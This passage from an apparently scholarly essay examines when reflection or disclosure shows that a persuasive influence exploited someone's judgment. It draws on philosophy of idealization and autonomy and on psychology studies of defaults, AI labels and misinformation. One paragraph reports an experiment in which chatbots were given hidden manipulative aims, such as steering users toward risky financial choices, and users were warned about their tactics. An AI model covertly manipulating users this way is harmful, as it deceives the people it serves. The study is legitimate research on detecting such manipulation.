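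Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but victims of successful brainwashing also agree with the result. The fact that galaxy Joe developed out of Joe doesn't settle much either. If an ant's mind were enlarged until it was godlike, few people would treat its opinions as the last word on what is good for ants.

We can keep galaxy Joe out of the endorsement test by requiring less idealization. A month of reading and conversation is enough for many questions about kitchens or burglars, and afterward people can usually still explain themselves to their earlier selves. But galaxy Joe is still a good counterexample to the idea that more idealization is always better, because past some point further idealization makes the verdict less clearly the person's own, even though it is better informed.

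### Enoch's challenge

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked what entitles a subjectivist to idealize at all. In Sobel's account, the argument starts with a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put in a fresh battery before you look, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a working watch tracks it better. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch would always be correct and you would have no reason to change the battery.

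Subjectivists think desires are related to value as this strange watch is related to time. On their view, desires make things good, and there are no independent facts about goodness for desires to track. So subjectivists can't defend idealization by saying that informed desires are more accurate. Enoch considered three other defenses.

A subjectivist could point out that idealized desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that one could construct many theories with plausible results, and a good one needs more in its favor. Adding information just because it removes counterexamples is ad hoc.

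Another defense, which Lewis had suggested, appeals to ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully and trust the desires that result. Enoch agreed that people do this, but thought they do it because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent truths about value to discover. If so, the practice supports treating informed desires as evidence of value, but not the idea that those desires create value.

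Finally, a subjectivist could admit that ordinary thinking about value assumes such truths, reject the assumption as a mistake, and offer idealized desires as the best replacement. Enoch conceded that his argument does not refute this revisionary position. The concession is large because, as Sobel notes, many leading subjectivists have presented their theories in this spirit. Enoch's argument leaves all other subjectivists with a dilemma. Their theory gives them a clear rationale for using actual desires, but the results are hopeless, and they have no rationale for idealizing those desires to get better results.

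One could also avoid the problem by giving up subjectivism. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) describes James Griffin's view that desires are subordinate to what is good, so that it is only reasonable to desire what is desirable. Reflection could then track what is good. But a test based on this view would need the ground truth about values that the endorsement test is meant to do without.

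Sobel replied that idealization does track an independent fact, namely what an option would be like. Suppose we want to know which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. We vary the order, have her rinse her mouth between samples, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. These precautions make sense even though we have no idea which flavor ought to win. In the same way, we give a person information about her options so that she responds to the options themselves. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get, so in a sense she doesn't really want the actual marriage.

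Sobel also denied that subjectivists should favor actual desires by default. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may have no desire for it, but if she would love it, it need not be alien to her good. He also doubted that anyone idealizes in order to get the answers they want, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want that a different idealization would serve that purpose better.

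Enoch did not accept this, and his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returns to the fact that philosophers who reduce value to our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. One can press this point against Sobel, who admits that a misinformed desire is still a desire. A subjectivist needs some reason for thinking that it matters less. Sobel's answer also covers only improvements that help a person predict what her options would be like, so calm or consistency would count only if it helped her do that.

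How much Enoch's challenge matters for exploits depends on whether a later rejection is evidence of an exploit or part of what makes something an exploit. In the kitchen case it can be evidence. There are facts about what other shops charge, so we have the same reason to improve the customer's information as an owner has to make a watch more accurate. The woman who watched the video may have every fact right and differ from her later self only in how she weighs them. If so, her later rejection is what makes the video an exploit under the definition being examined, and we can fairly ask why her judgment after a month should overrule the one she made that night. Sobel's answer helps a little, because after a month she may have a better idea of what ten years in prison is like.

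She could also reply that she gives the later judgment more authority. This is reasonable, but it means that her own attitudes determine how she should reflect. If we use her present attitudes, she can't be wrong about the method, even if she belongs to a sect and thinks that proper reflection consists of rereading the founder's letters. If we use the attitudes she would have after ideal reflection, we must already know which reflection is ideal. Reflection also has no natural stopping point, since if a thousand years of thought would improve on a month, a million might improve on a thousand. For detecting exploits, a sensible compromise is to use a method of reflection that she accepted before the exposure and still accepts after it. This would exclude a method she first accepted when a sect recruited her last week, but not one she learned from a sect that raised her.

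Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked that it can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. In his view, the central idea of subjectivism requires us to idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, describes a 2019 paper that takes the opposite side by arguing that subjectivists needn't say that what benefits you depends on the attitudes you would have if you were fully informed or rational. (Lin is not a subjectivist, partly because such theories have implausible implications about the well-being of newborn babies.) One way to avoid idealization, which Sobel attributes to Donald Hubin, is to count only what people actually want for its own sake. The woman with the sweetheart wants to marry him as a means to a happy life with him. Her actual wants and the facts about the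 marriage are enough to show that a miserable marriage would not give her what she wanted, so we don't need to consult an informed version of her.

The harder cases are wants that people have adapted to oppression. A woman who grew up expecting only to obey her husband may come to want nothing more. Such cases are a common reason to idealize, but Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace her wants by appealing to ideal conditions such as perfect autonomy. He thinks the simplest subjectivism can already explain why her well-being should not be limited to getting what she has learned to want, and that such cases therefore count against idealizing.

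Even if Lin and Lemaire are right about well-being, the endorsement test can't drop the idealization, because it defines an exploit by a verdict after reflection. Hubin's approach does suggest a simpler test for some cases, which is whether a judgment serves what the person already wanted for its own sake, given the true facts. The decision to buy the kitchen fails this test if all she wanted was a good kitchen at a fair price. The test doesn't help with the novel, because the novel changes what the reader wants for its own sake.

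### Recent criticism of extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal depends on people agreeing, at least on some things, once they have reflected enough. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, call the underlying assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually reach the same conclusions about ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which one can replace and still have a consistent geometry. In their view, coherent extrapolated volition treats the disagreements we observe as errors for idealization to filter out. But people have long disagreed about whether fair shares should be equal or depend on need or effort, and the studies they cite suggest that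 some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. They would rather have AI designers ask how people who disagree can live together, and look to methods societies already use, such as courts, negotiation and habits of compromise.

This is good evidence that we shouldn't expect ordinary reflection to produce agreement, but it doesn't show what would happen under ideal conditions, which no one has ever been in. Yudkowsky also wanted a machine to act only where extrapolated wishes cohere, so lasting disagreement would reduce what the machine should do under his proposal, perhaps to very little, but wouldn't make the proposal incoherent.

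The endorsement test gives a separate result for each person, so the woman who watched the video and her neighbor can go on disagreeing. But it does require her own reflections to converge, and Leibo and colleagues give no reason to assume they will. Their position also makes it harder to set a single standard of suitable reflection for everyone. People who settle hard questions by consulting their elders may not consider a month alone with crime statistics to be reflection.

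Other critics think even perfect agreement would be the wrong standard. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want developers to train AI systems to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful whatever their users prefer, and to adapt to people's differing values only within those limits. They approve of Yudkowsky's move from revealed preferences to an idealized target, but object that his target is "volitional all the way down". What counts as correct still depends on what humanity would want, which we could know only by carrying out the whole extrapolation. They argue that accuracy and honesty are preconditions for achieving almost any goal, and that developers can check for them today. They add that accuracy and competence are already built into the extrapolation, which begins by supposing that we knew more and thought faster.

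Honesty is different, because an idealized humanity might approve of some lies. If it endorsed deceiving people for their own good, a system that followed coherent extrapolated volition would deceive them. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this regardless of what anyone, idealized or not, wanted. The endorsement test can also permit deception, as the case of the smoker and his sister showed. A separate rule against deception would have ruled out her lie without waiting two years for his verdict.

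But that rule also has a source in reflection. Kazeev and Phan defend their limits as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. This appeals to reflective endorsement of general rules, not of particular judgments. It may well be the easier use of the idea, because people can decide whether they want to hear comforting lies before anyone has told them one, and without an ideal advisor. But the rules would not settle what to think of the campaign video. It was accurate, honest as far as it went and legal, and the woman might still take back the opinion she formed from it.

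## Knowing how the judgment was produced

A much smaller idealization adds only the knowledge of how the person came to hold the judgment. Suppose the makers of the campaign video about a burglary victim cut forty versions, showed them to test audiences, and released the one that moved the most people toward mandatory prison terms. Someone then tells this to the woman who watched it. If she takes her opinion back, the video exploited her judgment, and nobody has to work out what she would think after a month of reading. There is also a ground truth about how the video was selected, even if there is none for her opinion about prison.

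### Criticizing a belief by its origin

The idea owes much to the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who wanted to explain why people accept arrangements that harm them. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes the philosopher Raymond Geuss, whose 1981 book on the school described its aim as "making agents aware of hidden coercion" so that they can work out where their true interests lie.

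One objection is that a belief's origin doesn't show whether the belief is true. Someone who learned the capital of Mongolia from a liar may still have it right. Philosophers call ignoring this the genetic fallacy, and Geuss takes it seriously in the pages that Eagleton (1994) reprints in *Ideology*. He considers a person who has kept up a virtuous habit for purely narcissistic reasons, without admitting them to herself. When she recognizes them, she may lose some of her enthusiasm, but she can still see that the habit is good. Other beliefs are supported only by a motive that the believer couldn't acknowledge. A factory owner might think his workers too childish to handle higher wages only because believing it lets him enjoy his profits without guilt. Once he admits that, he has no reason left to believe it. Geuss concedes that one might wonder whether such pure cases exist.

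He calls the owner's belief reflectively unacceptable. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held the more specific view that a reflectively unacceptable outlook is one that "could only have been acquired under conditions of coercion". The wording is from Geuss's summary of Habermas, as quoted by a reviewer on LibraryThing.

Bernard Williams turned the idea into a test that people can apply to their own beliefs. Williams (2002), in *Truth and truthfulness*, starts from the principle that coercion can't justify itself. If the poor accept a social order only because the rich have the power to make them accept it, their acceptance doesn't make the order just. But Williams doesn't think that power discredits every belief it produces. Most pupils are in school under some compulsion, and what they learn about rivers is still true. He therefore asks whether a group would give up a belief if they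 properly understood how they had come to hold it. His example runs roughly as follows:

1. The disadvantaged members of a society believe that its distribution of power is basically just.
2. They notice that they believe this only because members of the more powerful party, whom Williams calls the instructors, trained them to.
3. They notice that the instructors' authority comes from the system, so the instructors are in a position to vouch for the system only if it is just.
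4. They see that the instructors would probably believe and teach the same thing even if it were false.

Their only reason to believe it was the instructors' word, which they now have no reason to accept. Geography lessons are different, because teachers have no obvious motive to lie about where rivers are, and the lessons themselves suggest other ways to find out.

Williams saw that people can only understand the history of a belief against the background of their other beliefs. Almost any belief will pass the test if that background is everything they currently think, but if they have to take an outsider's view of the world, the test adds little to the outsider's own criticism. He sensibly proposes that people start from their current beliefs and question them step by step, but this leaves open how far the questioning should go.

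The test works best when someone has relied on another person's authority, but the woman who watched the video did not take its makers' word for anything. She reacted to a victim's face, and she might reasonably say that any honest film about a burglary would have moved her the same way. The forty versions are a reason for suspicion, but she can know about them and keep her opinion without making a mistake.

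Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that a belief can fail Williams's test even when nobody has dominated the believer. A citizen may accept her government's account of itself because its power over some other group is part of her sense of who she is. Her acceptance is a product of the power it is supposed to justify, yet the government has not coerced her. This is a problem for a theory of state legitimacy, Aytac's subject, but less of a problem for a definition of exploits, which doesn't require anyone to have intended the influence. If the citizen would drop her view on noticing where it came from, we can reasonably say that something exploited her judgment.

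### A person engineered to approve

The people in Williams's example can still be dismayed by what they learn, but a more thorough manipulator would make sure they were pleased. Philosophers who study autonomy (a person's control over her own life and values) have argued about such cases for decades. Alfred Mele described one of the best known in 1995. Ann is an extremely hardworking philosopher who developed her values over many years. Beth is just as gifted but also cares about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values. Beth notices the change, thinks it over and wholeheartedly approves.

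Beth also passes the test in Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory. Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about one's own desires. Two addicts may crave the same drug equally strongly, but one wishes the craving would not move him to act, while the other is content that it does. Only the unwilling addict acts against a will he regards as his own. Beth wants to work all day and wants that desire to govern her, so by this standard the desire is hers. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, arguing that everyone's character comes from circumstances they didn't control and that it makes no difference whether anyone planned those circumstances.

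Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still just a desire. If the addict's craving needs approval from a second desire before it counts as his own, it is unclear why the second doesn't need approval from a third, and so on without end. Frankfurt first replied that a person can stop the series by committing himself decisively. Later he said that it ends when the person is satisfied, meaning he has no inclination to change his attitudes. That may stop the regress, but satisfaction is easy to engineer, since Beth's brainwashers only have to remove her inclination to change back.

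Gerald Dworkin added a condition he called procedural independence. A person's approval counts only if she formed it without influences that undermine her ability to reflect, such as hypnotic suggestion, manipulation or coercive persuasion. Beth's approval fails this condition because the brainwashing produced it along with her values. However, manipulation is one of those influences, and the endorsement test was supposed to explain what manipulation of a judgment is, so Dworkin's condition needs another way to tell which influences undermine reflection. It must also allow for upbringing, which shapes children before they can reflect much.

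On John Christman's 1991 account, whether a desire is autonomous depends on how it formed. It is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits reflection, and she must be minimally rational and not deceiving herself. The old Beth would surely have resisted, so Beth fails this test too. But suppose the brainwashers had spent the first month making her like the idea of being remade, without otherwise affecting her reasoning. She could then have watched the rest of the process calmly and passed the test.

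Christman's condition can also reject harmless influences, such as the piano lessons of a boy who fought every one but grew up to love music. In 2009 Christman changed the question to whether a person would feel alienated from a value when reflecting on its history in a variety of circumstances. The pianist now passes this test, but so does Beth, unless she would stop approving in some circumstances.

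On Mele's own account, Beth's values are not autonomous, whatever she thinks of them, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, she can't shed the results, and she didn't arrange it herself. The last condition exempts a smoker who pays a hypnotist to make him hate cigarettes. The drawback of this account is that neither Ann nor Beth could discover by introspection which of them had been brainwashed, because they now have the same psychology.

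Most people probably agree with Mele about Beth, but his verdict doesn't depend on whether she endorses her values. Habermas's criterion doesn't rule out those values either, since Ann acquired the same ones without coercion. If we want to say that the brainwashers exploited Beth's judgment, we can let Beth as she was before the brainwashing decide, as in the review version of the test. Otherwise we need a separate rule against bypassing people's reasoning, whatever they say about it later.

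### What it takes to correct a judgment

These theories mostly assume that someone who rejects an influence can remove its effect. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued in 1994 that people often can't. They used the term "mental contamination" for an unwanted judgment, emotion or action that results from mental processing people are unaware of or can't control. To correct for it, a person has to know about the influence, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust her response.

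Suppose the video raised the woman's support for mandatory prison terms by 20 points on a 100-point scale. She can't observe the size of this effect, so she guesses it and subtracts her guess. If she guesses 8, she keeps 12 points of the video's influence while sincerely believing she has corrected for it. If she guesses 35, she ends up 15 points below her support before the video, and may have discarded a fair consideration along with the influence of the music and editing.

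Wilson and Brekke, in a passage quoted by Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), report that awareness of a bias eliminated it in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty and Wegener, 1993) describes earlier work suggesting that people who try to correct for the influence of context can also overcorrect, biasing their judgments in the opposite direction. For example, a manager who worries that she likes an applicant because they went to the same school may rate him lower than a stranger would.

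### Defaults that people know about

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as a box already ticked on a form. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether defaults still work on people who know about them. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50. (The article gives their number once as 758 and once as 1,027.) They filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document saying what treatment a person wants if they become too ill to decide. For five treatments, including feeding tubes and dialysis, the form had either the life-prolonging or the comfort-oriented answer already ticked.

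The researchers chose the default at random and told some participants about it before they filled in the form and the others afterward. Everyone learned that another group had received the opposite default, so nobody had reason to read it as a recommendation. All participants then completed a second form with nothing ticked in advance.

| When participants chose | Chose comfort after comfort default | Chose comfort after life-prolonging default | Gap |
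|---|---|---|---|
| Before they knew about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| After a warning, on the first form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After learning about it later, on the blank second form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Disclosure removed roughly a third to two-fifths of the effect. Among people who learned about the default afterward, almost all of the change came from those who had started with the life-prolonging answers. The result for warned participants is less secure than it appears in the table. Their gap was statistically significant for only one of the five treatments, dialysis, although the average over all five was also significant.

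Defaults made no detectable difference on the broader question of whether to prioritize comfort or a longer life. More than three-quarters of responses favored comfort in every condition. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these highly educated participants had firmer views on the overall goal. But Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave real advance directives to 132 seriously ill patients in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), and the default had a large effect on the overall goal as well.

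Later experiments also found that defaults often still influence people who have been told about them. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues reported in 2018 that a preset contribution to climate protection raised what people gave, and that telling them about its likely influence or its purpose did not noticeably reduce the effect. Mary Steffel and colleagues found in 2016 that disclosing defaults made the people who set them seem more ethical but did little to weaken the defaults' effect. Getting people to articulate their own preferences weakened it more. The limited effect of disclosure fits Wilson and Brekke's account, because people who are warned that a ticked box may sway them still don't know how much it has done so.

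### Labels on messages written by AI

A label that identifies a message as AI-written reveals less about an influence than a warning about a default does, because it identifies the author but not how the message persuades. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 92 percent of those who saw a label believed it, the AI label did not make the messages less persuasive.

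It is not obvious that the AI label should have made the messages less persuasive. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, the texts were deliberately factual and logical, which may have protected them from the usual skepticism about AI. A reader persuaded by a good argument has no need to change her mind back when she learns that a machine wrote it. The data are also from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

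Labels affect how people regard a text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that readers thought labeled content was less accurate, but that the labels had limited effects beyond that. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which announcing up front that AI had produced a public health message made the message less credible, and readers retained 17 percent less of it. When there was no announcement, people who found out later trusted the source much less.

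The Debrief reports another experiment in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible to readers and misinformation more credible. If readers were trying to correct for an influence, they adjusted in the wrong direction in both cases. Wilson and Brekke's conditions allow for this, since the readers knew that an influence existed but not which way it had pushed them. A label that gives people a true fact about a judgment's origin can therefore make the judgment worse.

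### Warnings about specific tactics

Much more detailed disclosure has worked better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people in the United States each exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot, asking for advice without knowing that it had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. For 238 of them, a notice appeared after the third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply, and they could click to see the phrase highlighted, the tactic named and the hidden aim explained.

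Without the warnings, people moved an average of 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, on a scale from 0 to 100. With them, people moved 3.3 points and trusted the chatbot's intentions far less. The warnings had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow its advice. Confidence in their final belief rose by about 11 points among people who got warnings, and by a similar amount in the other group.

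These warnings arrived during the conversation, so they may have worked mainly by keeping people from being persuaded, which is easier than undoing persuasion afterward. Participants who had received no warnings learned the truth in a debriefing and then rated the advice lower. But the researchers did not ask them to rate the belief itself again, so we don't know whether they gave it up.

The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so a person who distrusted everything after the notice would have done well. With a good adviser, the same attitude would produce false alarms. The interface took its labels from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which real users won't have access to. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Reliable disclosure of tactics would therefore require a better detector,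 or access to the plans of a system that may be trying to hide them.

### When the influence remains

An influence may persist after disclosure because the person endorses it, as with a good argument written by a machine. That explanation fits the advance directives less well, because a random default is no reason to want a feeding tube, and participants knew that others had received the opposite one. The 11-point gap on the blank form means that some people's answers still depended on which form they happened to get. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the default may have led participants to think about the choice in a way that made the default look sensible. Participants may also have been unwilling to reconsider, or have wanted to be consistent. If the default did shape their thinking, they could sincerely endorse their answers for reasons they might never have thought of if the other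 box had been ticked.

It helps to ask people about the influence as well as the judgment. The woman might say that she knows what the video did to her and wishes it would stop, but that she still feels burglars belong in prison. She is then in the position of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and the verdict should be "reject" even though her opinion hasn't moved. (With a retracted factual claim this is simpler, because researchers can check whether people go on relying on something they know to be false.)

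But she can reject an influence in this way only if she can tell that it is still there. People who think they have corrected for the video will report that their opinion is now their own, and in the example above they would be wrong by 12 points. Researchers could measure the average difference between people who saw the video and similar people who didn't, though not how much the video changed her own opinion. If they told her the average, she would at least have an estimate of the effect's direction and size, instead of having to guess, when deciding whether to reject it.

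## Whether thinking longer undoes a manipulated judgment

The woman who watched the campaign video may not know how much of its influence to subtract, but her judgment might correct itself if she thought about prison terms for longer. The continuation version of the endorsement test depends on this, because there is reason to prefer her verdict after a month to tonight's only if the extra thinking improves her judgment.

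Psychologists disagree about whether thinking longer corrects mistakes. On the classical account, people make mistakes because they answer from intuition without checking, so deliberation should remove errors, whichever side they favor. On the rival account, motivated reasoning, people look for arguments that support the conclusions they want to be true, often the ones their political group holds. Deliberation should then cause entrenchment, strengthening a manipulated judgment instead of undoing it. Skilled reasoners might be the worst affected, since they are better at finding arguments.

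Suppose a Democrat sees a false headline that is good news for Democrats. On the classical account, thinking longer will make her believe it less, but if she reasons like a lawyer, to defend her own side, it will make her believe it more.

### Careful thinkers and false headlines

In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand tested these predictions on 3,446 Americans recruited online in 2017. Participants rated the accuracy of true and false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Some of the false headlines suited Democrats, such as a report that a court had granted authority to remove Donald Trump, and others suited Republicans. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents,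 but it costs 5.

People who did well on the puzzles were better at telling true headlines from false ones, with correlations of 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second. They were not more inclined to believe false headlines that favored their party, which they should have been if they were using their skill to defend it. Among supporters of Hillary Clinton, puzzle scores correlated negatively with belief in such headlines in both studies, at −0.25 and −0.20. Among Trump supporters, the correlations were −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.14.

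These correlations are modest, and people who are good at puzzles differ from others in more than how long they think. The false headlines were also fairly easy to spot. When Pennycook and Rand analyzed each headline separately, they found that high scorers were more doubtful of implausible headlines and more likely to believe plausible ones. That is sensible, but someone who wanted to fool careful readers would make the false claim plausible, and these results give little reason to think that careful reading would then help.

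### A fast answer followed by a slow one

To find out what thinking itself does, experimenters have to vary how much of it people do. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, had participants answer the same question twice:

1. The participant memorized a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid, which occupied some of the working memory that deliberation requires.
2. With the dots still in mind, they saw a headline and had seven seconds to answer whether it accurately described something that had really happened.
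3. They saw the same headline again, with no dots to remember and no time limit, and gave a final answer.

A second group answered only once, taking as long as they liked. In the main experiment, 1,012 participants each judged 16 political headlines. Another 623 people took part in a pretest with nonpolitical headlines.

After a chance to think, people believed fewer false headlines, while their belief in true ones barely changed. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third. The improvement was about the same whether or not a headline suited the participant's politics, as the classical account predicts.

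Thinking longer corrected some hasty errors but did not reduce partisan bias. Participants were more likely to believe headlines that favored their own side, and this preference was as strong in their final answers as in their fast ones. If a manipulator exploits people's loyalties, a slower second answer may be just as biased as the first.

The fast answers also seem to have affected the later ones. On headlines that went against their politics, people who had first answered in a hurry ended up believing more false headlines and fewer true ones than people who had never been hurried. The pretest showed a similar effect, though Bago and colleagues found none for headlines that participants wanted to believe. In the continuation version of the test, a person always starts reflecting after she has formed a judgment, so that judgment could act as an anchor and make her verdict worse. A two-path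 comparison could detect this problem, and the experimenters in effect ran one, with the hurried answer as the influence being tested.

### A table about gun control

The best-known evidence for motivated reasoning among skilled thinkers comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which covers both mathematical ability and the habit of using numbers carefully. Each participant then read about an invented study and decided what its results showed. In one version, the study compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the figures:

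| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 16% |

Participants did not see the last column. There were more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one, so the reader has to compare proportions. Crime fell in 75 of 298 cities with a ban and in 21 of 128 without one, so in these invented data crime fell more often in cities with a ban. A hasty reader might notice only that crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75, or that it rose in more cities with a ban (223) than without one (107). Both comparisons wrongly suggest that the ban backfired.

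Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. Two other versions presented the same numbers as results for a skin cream that might cure or worsen a rash, a question on which the parties have no position.

Fifty-nine percent of participants got the task wrong. Among roughly the most numerate tenth, 75 percent read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57 percent did so for the gun table. Numeracy helped a lot when the right answer suited a participant's politics. When the data showed that the gun ban had worked, a highly numerate liberal Democrat was 32 percentage points more likely than a less numerate one to read the table correctly. When the data showed that the ban had failed, the advantage was 11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Conservative Republicans showed the opposite pattern.

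The political gap was therefore widest among the most numerate. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side, compared with 25 points for the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues explain this by selective effort. Even a skilled reader accepts the easy reading of the table if it is welcome, but if it is unwelcome, she looks for a mistake and has the ability to find one. Someone who reflected on a manipulated judgment in this way would examine it closely only if she already disliked it.

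The 20-point difference, between 45 and 25 points, had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly have been as low as 4. Later results have mostly gone against the finding. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment after fixing their analysis plan, and other researchers have described the results as inconsistent or mixed. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent team that reproduced the effect, in Australia, six that failed to, and three with mixed results.

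Kahan and his coauthor Ellen Peters answered early critics by objecting to their samples. They and Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), pointed out that one failed replication had used only 66 students. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore asked a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans about five contentious issues, after one of the original researchers had confirmed that the panel was suitable.

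People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the political gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. The original experiment found the opposite pattern, although the difference between the halves here was not statistically reliable. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, from 2024, again found biased readings of data. More numerate people were better at telling the results of two invented studies apart, but it was unclear whether numeracy made them lean more toward their own side.

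Political bias thus seems to affect how people read the data, but it is doubtful that skilled thinkers are more biased. Neither result is direct evidence of what happens when one person thinks for longer, because numeracy is a lasting trait and the experimenters did not vary how much anyone deliberated.

Presenting data more clearly may improve judgment more than extra effort does. Yu and Opfer showed 1,000 people the same kind of data both as a table and as two lines of equal length, shaded to show the proportions. Participants were 75 percent more accurate with the lines, whether or not the data supported their politics, so many of the mistakes must have come from the difficulty of comparing fractions. Someone reflecting on the campaign video might gain more from a clear chart of reoffending rates than from another evening studying the raw figures.

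### Reasoning from a planted belief

Another problem with studies of motivated reasoning is that Republicans and Democrats differ in what they believe about the world as well as in the group they belong to. A person who doubts a study because it contradicts much of what she knows may not be defending her party. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2021) reports three studies that measured both party and prior factual beliefs. Party had an effect of its own, which was no larger among more sophisticated thinkers, but the effect of prior beliefs grew fairly consistently with sophistication.

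In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) varied deliberation directly. Participants read six arguments about climate change, three supporting the scientific consensus and three opposing it, and rated how much they agreed with each. One group had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a dot pattern, and the other had no constraints.

Extra thought moved people in opposite directions on the contrarian arguments. People who already accepted climate change agreed with them less, by about 8 points on the agreement scale in each of two studies, while people who denied it agreed more, by 13 points in one study and 10 in the other. Republicans who accepted climate change moved the same way as others who accepted it, so the difference came from beliefs, not party. Deliberation made no detectable difference to agreement with the arguments that supported the consensus.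 Familiarity may explain this. In a further experiment with 4,733 people, participants found those arguments more familiar, and deliberation amplified prior beliefs most when an argument was new.

Thinking longer therefore led deniers further from the truth. Bago and colleagues suspect that the deniers were honestly trying to fit new claims to what they already believed, but concede that the results are equally compatible with people looking for excuses to keep a cherished opinion. (Other researchers announced a replication in June 2025, which SIPS lists as *Motivated Reasoning* (2025).) Whether the deniers were reasoning honestly matters less for the endorsement test than for theories of irrationality, because even an entirely honest reasoner can remain misled by a planted belief.

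A small calculation shows how. Suppose a false leaflet has made a man 90 percent sure that a factory is polluting the river. A newspaper then reports that the factory is clean. He thinks there is an even chance that the newspaper is reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise, its reports are no better than coin flips. If the factory is polluting, he would expect to read such a report 25 percent of the time, and if it is clean, 75 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, his new confidence that the factory is polluting should be

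(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75.

So a correct report from a newspaper he half trusts still leaves him fairly sure of the falsehood, and it lowers his estimate of the probability that the newspaper is reliable from 50 percent to about 17 percent. A neighbor who never saw the leaflet, and who began with only a 10 percent suspicion of the factory, would raise her estimate to 64 percent. Both have reasoned well, but he will give the newspaper's next correction much less weight than she will.

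Real people probably rely on their prior opinions at least this much. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did.

This helps explain why the climate results differ from those on headlines. Someone who reads that a court has ordered the president's removal already knows a lot about courts and presidents, and a few more seconds let her use that knowledge. The leaflet instead damaged the knowledge the man would need to check it. Thinking harder is more likely to expose a falsehood that conflicts with a person's other beliefs than one she has already incorporated into them.

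### When thinking changes the opinion

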